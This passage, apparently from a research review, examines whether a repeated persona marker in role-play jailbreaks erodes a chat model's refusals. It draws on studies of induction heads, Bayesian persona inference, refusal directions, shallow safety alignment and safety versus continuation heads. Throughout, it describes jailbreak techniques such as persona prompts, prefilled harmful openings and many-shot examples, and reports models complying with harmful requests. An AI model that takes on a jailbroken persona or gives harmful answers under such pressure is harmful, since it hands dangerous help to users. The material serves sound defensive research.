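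In natural loops, the model assigned high probability to the repeated tokens from the start. In induced loops, that probability started much lower, rose sharply around the second cycle, and then approached the level of the natural loops. Part of the initial gap comes from the experimental design. The natural prompts had already led the model to produce the repeated passage, whereas the first copy in an induced prompt had no such lead-in.

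Mahaut and Franzon then estimated how much each attention head promoted the token that would continue the loop, compared with the most likely token that would break it. Two heads promoted both natural and induced loops. In natural loops, these heads did not peak until the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. This suggests that natural loops may begin for other reasons and then engage the copying mechanism. Another head was active mainly in induced loops, while one that strongly promoted natural loops counteracted induced ones.

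Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Mahaut and Franzon put several cycles into the prompt and used top-p sampling. The induced loops usually kept the same wording even at high values of $p$. The natural loops often kept repeating, but in different words.

Forced self-repetition looks more like the induced kind, because the copies come from an instruction rather than the model's own tendency to get stuck. If so, the marker's wording should be very stable under sampling. But the resemblance is only partial, because a chat model has an explicit instruction to write the marker, so its confidence doesn't have to start low, and each reply puts new text between the copies.

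### Heads that oppose repetition

In the induced loops, some heads favoured tokens that would break the loop. The number of these heads and the strength of their effect grew with each cycle. In the natural loops, Mahaut and Franzon found no head that significantly favoured such tokens. They saw a similar pattern in Pythia-6.9B, but that result is less reliable because they ran the model at reduced precision.

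Researchers had already found heads of this type in other models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "anti-induction" heads, which find an earlier match as an induction head does but make the token that followed it *less* likely. In GPT-2 Small, head L10H7 had the strongest such effect on repeated random tokens and also ranked first for suppressing copies in a task with ordinary sentences. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses evidence that L10H7 suppresses copying in general, not just the copying of false statements. Heads like this would probably work against any repeated marker, whether or not the character was harmless.

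The ablations by Bajaj and colleagues are consistent with this, since removing heads with low induction scores often increased copying. Those heads may have suppressed copying, or they may only have diluted the effect of the induction heads.

Growing opposition could limit how much a marker gains from repetition, but it did not stop the loops in Pythia, where every induced prompt led to repetition. That evidence covers only around a dozen copies, because the outputs were at most 300 tokens long and a typical cycle was about 25 tokens. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into token predictions without switching the head off, and Barez and colleagues warn that such translations cannot establish what causes the model's final choice.

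Very long runs of repetition can fail in another way. Yona and colleagues studied models that were told to repeat a single word but often ended up writing unrelated text. They link this failure to attention sinks. The risk is probably lower for a persona marker, which has ordinary text between its copies.

### What the circuit predicts for a persona marker

Suppose every reply opens with the marker "Captain Saltbeard:". The same formatting tokens come before it each time, so an induction head can match them with the start of every earlier reply and promote "Captain". It can then use each token of the name to promote the next. This circuit should therefore copy the marker reliably, as in the tests with fixed phrases by Yan and colleagues.

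After the marker, the head promotes whatever followed it in earlier replies, whether that was "Arr" or the start of a refusal. The circuit therefore has no built-in tendency to favour the jailbroken persona.

This effect should weaken quickly as the reply moves on to new text. By the middle of a paragraph about wine stains, the current words no longer match the marker, so a token-level head should no longer attend to the text that followed it. A signature at the *end* of each reply should have even less effect through these heads, because the user's message comes next. For the marker to affect the whole reply, other heads would need to carry the character's meaning forward, or the first few words would need to set the tone for the rest.

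An experiment could separate these possibilities by removing token-level heads during a role-play with a label. If the label became unreliable but the pirate talk continued, then the persona did not depend on copying the label. If both disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because removing the heads might have damaged the model's writing more generally.

The evidence for these predictions comes mostly from small models, and often from base models, which have no chat training. Small models can exaggerate the effects of repetition. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that artificially activating features linked to repetition made GPT-2 Small repeat itself more than Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B did. The smallest Pythia model that Mahaut and Franzon tested, with 70 million parameters, looped in 98.9% of its continuations,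 and its natural and induced loops relied on the same two heads.

Chat training does not seem to remove induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues found that average induction scores differed by at most 0.04 between the base and chat versions of their four models. Models with similar scores can still behave differently, though. After the repeated word, the base version of Mistral tended to write that word again, while the chat version favoured the word that had followed it in the list.

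## From repeated words to an inferred character

A persona marker could influence a whole reply, not just the next few words, if the model treats it as a clue to who is writing. If a letter mentions "my patients" and "the night shift", guessing that the writer works in a hospital helps the model continue it. That guess makes some opinions, worries and turns of phrase more likely, including ones that have not yet appeared in the letter. According to Marks and colleagues, whose account *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses, language models learn to make such guesses because simulating a person-like agent is an effective way to predict text.

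Unlike copying, this kind of inference could introduce traits that nobody has mentioned. But how much the model can infer depends on how much the text reveals about its author.

### Belief as a running total

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. Given a text $x$, they compare the hypothesis that its author has a persona $c$ with the hypothesis that its author does not, $c'$. By Bayes' rule,

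$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which measure how plausible the persona was before the text. The second is how much more probable the text is if the author has the persona than if the author doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds of the persona equal the log prior odds plus the accumulated evidence.

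Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires to give the model evidence of a persona. Each context contained a series of questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each with the yes or no that someone with the persona would answer. They assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability for every answer it predicts wrongly. The hypothesis that the persona is present predicts all $N$ answers correctly and the hypothesis that it is absent predicts none, so the evidence for the persona should grow in proportion to $N$.

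Real models learn from examples more slowly than this. Earlier studies had found that a model's surprise at the $n$-th example, above a minimum that never goes away, shrinks roughly as $A n^{-\alpha}$. Adding this up over $N$ examples gives

$$\int_0^N A n^{-\alpha} \, dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the complete formula is

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

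Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples lose value. The term $a m$ is the effect of steering, which pushes the model's internal activity toward the persona with strength $m$. In an ordinary chat, $m$ is zero.

Only part of this comes from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner would count each independent example in full, but language models don't, so the exponent adjusts for the difference.

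### The questionnaire experiments

Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The five main personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions and would answer yes to half and no to the other half, so a model could not match it just by copying the most common answer. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the context and averaged the results over 100 random selections for each number of questions.

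The probability of an answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve. It barely moved at first, rose quickly around 50%, and levelled off near 100%. The formula predicts this shape because a given step in log odds changes a probability of 50% much more than one of 1% or 99%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed the same pattern but needed only a few examples.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data from the smaller Llama model, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the held-out data came from different steering strengths, not from longer contexts. The test therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of a hundred examples from the first ten. The researchers also fitted four parameters to each combination of model and persona, and many of the averages they fitted were close to 1.

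An S-shaped curve does not prove that a model has inferred a character, either. The formula did almost as well (0.96) on a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for sentences about finance. The Bayesian reading has some theoretical support, since Xie and colleagues showed that an ideal predictor trained on certain artificial data would infer hidden causes from its context by Bayes' rule. But as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes, that result rests on specific assumptions and does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

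### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the prior odds of a pirate persona are 1 to 100, $\gamma = 1$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. These values do not come from any experiment. The log prior odds are then $\ln(1/100) = -4.61$, so the persona reaches even odds when $\sqrt{N} = 4.61$, or at about 21 examples.

| Informative examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.61 | 1% |
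| 1 | −3.61 | 2.6% |
| 5 | −2.37 | 8.6% |
| 10 | −1.44 | 19% |
| 21 | −0.02 | 49% |
| 40 | 1.72 | 85% |
| 100 | 5.39 | 99.5% |

So 21 replies that each show something new about the pirate would raise the persona's probability to about 50%. Now suppose the replies are ordinary assistant prose whose only pirate content is the signature "Captain Saltbeard". If all the signatures together carry one example's worth of information, $N$ is effectively 1 and the probability stays near 3%, even after a hundred replies.

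The number of examples needed to reach even odds depends heavily on the prior. Five are enough with prior odds of 1 to 10, while 1 to 1,000 requires 48. Models may also give their prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested nine models on arithmetic problems after an outside source had proposed an answer. The models gave their own initial leanings only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule calls for. If a model similarly gave its prior about a persona a weight of 0.4, the pirate would reach even odds after three or four examples.

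The formula does not determine how many examples a repeated marker counts as. Bigelow and colleagues drew their examples at random from the questionnaires and did not test duplicates.

### Why a copy adds so little

Three reporters who each watched a fire give a reader three accounts to compare, but three newspapers that print the same agency story give only one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for cases in between. If $k$ sources have normally distributed errors with equal variance, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, then together they are worth

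$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With $\rho = 0$ this is $k$, and with $\rho = 1$ it is 1 however large $k$ gets. For anything in between, the value approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

The ceiling matters because replies in one chat are never fully independent. The same instruction affects all of them, and each reply depends on the earlier ones. As a rough illustration, we can replace $N$ with $k_{\text{eff}}$ in the pirate calculation. With a correlation of just 0.1, 21 replies count as 7 independent ones, and the persona's probability is 12%. No number of replies can count as more than 10, so the probability never passes 19%. The formula is about measurement errors, not characters, so these figures only show how much a little dependence can lower the probability.

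For a fixed marker, $\rho$ should be close to 1. Once the first reply has ended with "Captain Saltbeard", both a pirate and an assistant playing along would sign the second one the same way, so the second signature does little to distinguish the two hypotheses.

### Whether models overcount copies

A language model might still count the copies separately. Each copy in the context receives its own share of attention, and the attention calculation has no built-in check for whether two pieces of text have the same origin, so a model would have to learn one in training.

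Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. They showed each claim to a model in one or more news reports and asked whether it was true. The copies had identical wording but came from different invented outlets. In some cases a note explained that they were all reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

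| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models clearly overcounted, and the note made no significant difference to them. Their overcounting is the best evidence that duplicates can shift a model's conclusions far more than they should. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, and it accepted none of the claims with the note.

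However, ten copies had less effect than three in both small models. Part of the fall in phi4 is an artefact, because some of its longer answers hit the length limit and were counted as rejections. Still, the hypothesis about forced self-repetition requires an effect that builds up over a long output, and here the effect peaked early.

The source of the copies also mattered. When all three came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The single-outlet case is closer to that of a persona marker, since the same speaker writes every copy. Judging whether a news report is true also differs from inferring a character, and a model could overcount copies in one task but not the other.

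More recent models differ widely in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) had models choose between conflicting claims and varied whether the reports came from independent evidence. This moved the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points, those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, and those of GPT-6 Sol by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied so heavily on each source's past accuracy that independence may have been unable to affect its choices.

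Some current models can discount shared sources precisely when told to, which is easier than working out how much evidence a given copy adds. Shao and colleagues instructed four models to count each source only once. In one set of 744 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer this rule implies every time, while GPT-6 Luna did so in only 165. But the reports in that set had independent errors despite their shared source labels, so Opus and Sol discarded useful evidence by following the rule, which made their estimates worse.

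### Characters inferred from harmless facts

Models can infer a character from little evidence if that evidence is varied. Before *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues published *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization* (2026), in which they put facts about Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each fact, such as his birthplace, his favourite music or a daily habit, was harmless and not enough by itself to identify him.

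Given about six facts, Llama answered with Hitler's details half the time when asked for its name, parents, and place and year of birth. As the number of facts grew, this share rose along an S-shaped curve that the formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted well. Llama's average alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score dropped only to between 70 and 80.

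None of the facts mentioned ethics or politics, so Llama must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler in training. This is strong evidence that a model can infer a character's values from its identity. But each fact gave the model new information, which a repeated marker does not.

The method barely changed the model's persona when the examples were about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, even with 90 examples in the context. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a model needs a coherent, widely known character to move toward.

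In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found something similar with 15 historical personas, again in Llama 3.3 70B. On average, the model adopted the persona's identity in 0% of its answers after two facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. These averages combine famous figures, which reached 80–100%, with obscure ones, which stayed at 0%. The model might therefore associate an invented name such as Captain Saltbeard only with pirates in general.

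Describing the character worked much better than leaving the model to infer it. With a system prompt describing the persona's identity, era and style, Llama adopted the identity in 100% of its answers and scored 59 out of 100 for the persona's worldview. The worldview score was 30 after 32 facts and 87 after extra training on in-character answers.

Based on these numbers, forced self-repetition may do little to strengthen a persona. A role-play prompt already names the character, so identity may be at its ceiling from the first reply. The worldview may still have plenty of room to deepen, but a marker only restates the name.

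### A marker as a switch

A marker could also get its meaning from the text around it. Berczi and colleagues filled a context with equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, and put formatting tags around only the Hitler facts. The model then took on Hitler's identity almost every time a new question had the tags, but stayed closer to the normal assistant when it did not. When the researchers moved the tags to the assistant answers, the pattern reversed, which shows that the model learned from the context which character went with the tags.

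"Captain Saltbeard" could work the same way. If every earlier reply paired the name with pirate talk, writing it again gives the model evidence that more pirate talk should follow. This is a better argument for markers than simple copying is, because the marker would select a whole way of writing.

However, the tags were informative because half the context lacked them. Forced self-repetition puts the marker on every reply, including any where the model has slipped back into assistant prose, so the model can't use it to tell which replies to imitate.

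Another experiment suggests that a marker could weaken its own persona. Berczi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity when a tag was present, and then showed it ordinary assistant answers. The rate at which the model took on the identity fell from 60% to 0% when those answers had the tag, but rose to 72% when they didn't. By analogy, a refusal signed "Captain Saltbeard" might weaken the jailbroken persona more than an unsigned refusal would. The analogy is loose, though, because training had built the link between tag and persona into that model's weights, while a chat can build it only through the context.

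### Evidence in a model's past answers

The researchers wrote the biographical facts, whereas forced self-repetition relies on the model's own output. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) looked for traces of a persona in answers that seem unrelated to it. Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B first played either a safe adviser or one who gave bad advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. They then answered yes or no to nonsense questions, such as whether jellyfish sway elegantly when raincoats study literature.

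How likely the model was to answer yes depended on the persona, and its answers to individual questions were a good guide to which persona it had just played. Radmard picked the most revealing questions, paired each with the answer a given persona favoured, and put these pairs into a new conversation with no persona prompt. In most cases, the unsafe persona's answers made unsafe advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did.

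The conference abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes this to "a drive for self-consistency", in which models act on personas that fit the behaviour in their context. Copying does not easily explain the effect, since the answers were only yes and no. But Radmard's summary gives no effect sizes, and choosing the most revealing questions made the effect as large as possible. The result was also fragile, since the effect in Mistral reversed when Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the answers, perhaps because unexplained dangerous advice in its context made the model defensive.

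A yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit of information. A marker that the model writes with a probability of 0.99 carries about 0.015 bits when it appears, because it was easy to predict.

Mistakes are a more familiar kind of evidence about an author. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models had to keep a running total by looking up each turn's word in a list and adding its number. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong.

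Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But they too made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues compare this to a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". In this experiment, a model's apparent past behaviour affected its later behaviour.

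Two features of this experiment limit what it implies about a marker. First, the repeated errors were themselves the behaviour being measured, whereas a marker such as a signature is not itself compliance or pirate talk. Second, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Those models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning. Many current chat models also reason before they answer, so they may be less prone to imitate their own past answers. But reasoning might protect less well against a persona, because a character's next line, unlike a sum, has no correct answer that a model can work out from scratch.

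### Text written to order

If someone reads a statement aloud because a judge has ordered it, listeners learn little about what that person believes. The same logic applies to a marker that a user has demanded. The relevant comparison is how likely each kind of author would be to write the marker *given the instruction* $I$:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{marker} \mid c, I)}{p(\text{marker} \mid c', I)}$$

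Suppose a model would obey with probability 0.99 in the pirate persona and 0.95 in its Assistant persona. Each marker then adds $\ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041$ to the log odds of the pirate persona. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, even an ideal reasoner that treated all 21 markers as independent would give the pirate persona a probability of only 2.3%. It would take about 112 markers to reach even odds.

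Details the model adds without being told to are much better evidence about the character than words it was told to repeat. If the user asked only for a signature and the reply also includes a complaint about the price of rum, the instruction does not explain the complaint. An instruction to restate the character's traits in new words each time falls in between, because the user requires the restatement but the model chooses what goes in it.

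It is unclear whether language models make this allowance. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar adjustment when it read that several reports had one source, but the smaller models did not. Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the more reliable of two sources 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' track records had no effect on which source's claims it accepted. A model might likewise be able to report that the user had demanded the signature and still treat the signature as a sign of character. The text also doesn't have to be the model's own. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt full of invented examples of an assistant misbehaving can lead a model to continue the pattern.

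The allowance also requires the instruction to be in view. In a very long chat, the software may make room by dropping the oldest messages, including the request for the signatures, while later signatures remain. An assistant would almost never sign itself "Captain Saltbeard" for no reason, so the signatures would then become strong evidence of a pirate. Even then, the number of copies would matter little to an ideal reasoner. If an unexplained signature were 1,000 times more likely from a pirate than from an assistant, a single signature would raise the odds of a pirate from 1:100 to 10:1.

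## How refusal competes with continuing the text

A model playing a character may still refuse a dangerous request. To refuse, it has to detect that the request is harmful and then act on that, and the second step can fail even when the first succeeds. The model also tends strongly to continue text it has begun. A persona marker could weaken refusal by interfering with either step or by strengthening this tendency. Researchers have studied all of these mechanisms, but not with a repeated marker.

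### Recognising harm and acting on it

To separate the two steps, researchers look for directions in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute at each token. They average the activations over harmful and harmless requests and subtract:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Adding a multiple of the direction $v$ to a model's activations while it runs shows how $v$ affects the model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" this way, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions.

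Chat software puts a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark the start of the assistant's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that at the last token of the message, activations for harmful requests grouped together even when the model went on to answer them. At the last formatting token, activations grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

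Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the only answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote the wording of a refusal more than a judgement that something is harmful.

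Persona jailbreaks appear to act mainly on the second step. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Persona prompts left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal before the model wrote its first token. Both signals came back strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to change the answer.

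In a first reply, the persona prompt takes effect before the model can write any marker. By a later reply, the input includes all the earlier markers, which might suppress refusal further, though Chua and colleagues did not test this.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead, in *JailbreakLens*, that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests look safe to the model. They trained classifiers on activations from safe and harmful prompts. In Llama-2-7B, these classifiers classified one fiction-based jailbreak as safe at every layer. But the classifiers used activations from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming answer or refusal. Most of the directions the classifiers learned also translated into words like "Sure" and "Sorry". The classifiers may therefore have detected that the model was about to comply, not that it had failed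 to recognise the harm.

If recognition survives a persona prompt, training can tie refusal to it. For harmful requests, Chua and colleagues used the loss

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations align with the two directions, and $m$ is the alignment that training aims for. They applied the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the rate of harmful answers fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. The models did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound alarming. The protection is easy to undo for anyone who can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to break it.

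### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Safety training changes the start of a reply far more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this "shallow safety alignment". They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its untrained base version at each position $k$:

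$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. This quantity is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The opening of a reply matters because a model tends to continue what has been started, and it will continue a refusal as readily as a harmful answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. When they started safety-trained models' replies with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

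Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write sample answers almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own replies, rarely supplies such examples either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training adjusts a model less when it already predicts the right token. The push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and $1-p$ is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 but 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training predicts the rest fairly well, so most of the learning happens at the start. Their proof assumes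 that later tokens are almost certain, but in real refusals they already treat a probability of around 0.5 as high, which would still leave a sizeable push. The effect therefore probably explains only part of the shallowness.

A marker at the start of every reply would occupy the positions where safety training has its strongest effect. If the protection depended strictly on position, even a short marker might weaken it. But the models that Berczi and colleagues tested could adopt a persona and still refuse, so refusal does not depend on the reply opening with an uninterrupted stock phrase. Any effect of position would also require only one copy of the marker, and would be as strong in the first reply as in the thirtieth.

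### Protecting the rest of the reply

To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed training on the missing examples, in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This made the models more robust to several common attacks. Lyu and colleagues extended the idea by searching for the points in a reply where the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and training it to return to a refusal from there.

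*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how deep such protection goes. For each token of an unsafe reply, it reports

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

where $q_t$ is the token's probability in the unaligned model and $p_t$ is its probability after safety training. A higher value means that training has made the token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, a staged training method raised the average from 3.3 to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model to about 8,000 times less likely.

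In a newer approach, *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before it replies. Training then mostly changes the assessment, near the decision, rather than a stock refusal phrase. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the model was using the decision.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, already have a stage like this. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding the reasoning text constant largely determined whether four open models refused. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence could determine whether they refused. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), an affirmative opening such as "Okay" can override the model's safety signals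 until the reasoning is under way. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sudden drop in the intention to refuse just before the final answer, and traces it to attention heads that work against refusal.

Findings about older chat models are harder to apply to current models that reason before they reply. If a persona marker appears only in the visible reply, the model may have decided whether to refuse before it writes the marker. Markers from earlier replies could still affect that decision, because they are in the context while the model reasons.

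### Heads that favour refusing and heads that favour continuing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the parts of a model that drive this competition. They studied LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under a jailbreak that exploits the tendency to continue text. They swapped the activity of one attention head at a time between a run in which the model refused and a run in which it complied, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Only a few heads had a large effect.

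They then switched off each of the ten most influential heads. If harmful answers became more common, they called it a safety head. If harmful answers became less common, they called it a continuation head. The table shows the share of harmful answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat under the jailbreak, on three standard sets of harmful requests:

| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
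|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads silenced | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads silenced | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

AdvBench has 520 requests, so amplifying the safety heads prevented about 60 of 83 harmful answers, and silencing the continuation heads prevented about 25. The comparison with random heads shows that the effect of silencing the continuation heads is not just a result of damaging the model. Deng and colleagues silenced the random heads but did not amplify them, so the comparison is not a proper control for amplifying the safety heads.

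A further experiment helps to fill that gap. At each token, Deng and colleagues ran the model normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified, and combined the three sets of scores:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

With $\alpha = 3$, LLaMA-2's rate of harmful answers fell to 11% on JailbreakBench and 10% on MaliciousInstruct. Steering random heads instead gave 24% and 53%, close to the original rates. The method also worked on Qwen, but Qwen's accuracy at following instructions dropped from 72.5% to 61.6%. A copy of Qwen trained to imitate the steered model kept the safety gains and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

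The safety heads seem to do different things in LLaMA-2 and Qwen. Deng and colleagues had each model say whether requests were harmful, in a test like Zhao and colleagues'. Silencing the safety heads in LLaMA-2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests those heads help it to recognise harm. Silencing them in Qwen made no difference. Amplifying them fivefold cut Qwen's detection rate from 97.1% to 44.6%, probably because it refused by answering "No" when the correct answer was "Yes". A persona that disrupted these heads might therefore impair recognition in one model and refusal in another.

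There may be no fixed set of safety heads even within one model. Like Deng and colleagues, He and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, but they measured how directly each head promoted words of refusal or agreement. They singled out one head for refusal and one for agreement, and neither is among the heads that Deng and colleagues name as examples. Both studies found that a small number of heads have a large influence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports the same concentration, and finds that jailbreak prompts reduce the combined influence of the eight most important heads in Llama-2.

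He and colleagues also tracked the refusal signal from token to token. In some replies the model refused at first and then gave the harmful answer, while the signal from its refusal head faded. This resembles the gradual weakening that the hypothesis predicts, but these replies contained no forced repetition that could have caused it. A fading signal also doesn't by itself show that refusal has weakened, because the signal was strongest early on even when the model refused a plain harmful request and never gave in.

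The experiments by Deng and colleagues are even less like a long role-play. They tested two small, old models on single requests and stopped each reply after 32 tokens, which is enough to write "Captain Saltbeard" a few times at most. None of the tests involved role-play or required the model to repeat a marker. The results show that strengthening or weakening particular heads can shift the balance between refusing and continuing the text. It is unknown whether repeating a name strengthens or weakens any of those heads.

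### Are continuation heads induction heads?

Despite their names, the induction heads that copy repeated text are not necessarily the continuation heads that favour a harmful answer. Researchers identify an induction head by what it attends to. A continuation head is one whose removal made harmful answers rarer under a particular jailbreak, whatever it attends to. It could promote agreeable openings, follow the user's instructions or carry information about the topic. If the same heads did both jobs, repeating a marker could plausibly make refusal less likely.

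The positions of the heads are only weak evidence of whether they are induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) places induction heads in the early-middle layers of twelve models and function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, slightly deeper. The most influential heads in LLaMA-2 were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of 32, which is rather late for induction heads. But the continuation head that Deng and colleagues give as an example is in layer 13, a plausible position for an induction head.

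A head can also do more than one job. Function-vector heads had higher induction scores than most other heads, even though the top 2% of heads for each score had no overlap in seven of the twelve models and only 5–15% overlap in the other five. Continuation heads might likewise do some copying without being induction heads in the usual sense.

The link between copying a marker and resisting refusal is a guess, but it would be easy to check. Feucht and colleagues have identified copying heads in the base version of Llama-2-7B, and chat training barely changed the average induction scores in the models that Bajaj and colleagues tested. Someone could measure the induction scores of the continuation heads, then disable the strongest induction heads and see whether harmful answers become rarer.

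### Reviving refusal in the middle of a reply

The best evidence that a role marker can affect refusal deep into an output comes from a defence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) interrupted harmful replies partway through by reinserting the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Models that had been continuing the harmful text often refused after the inserted tokens.

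This fits with what Zhao and colleagues say in a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*: removing the formatting tokens after a harmful request makes models refuse much less. During safety training, refusals repeatedly come right after these tokens, so the tokens may have become a strong cue to consider refusing.

The simpler version of the defence works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply so far.
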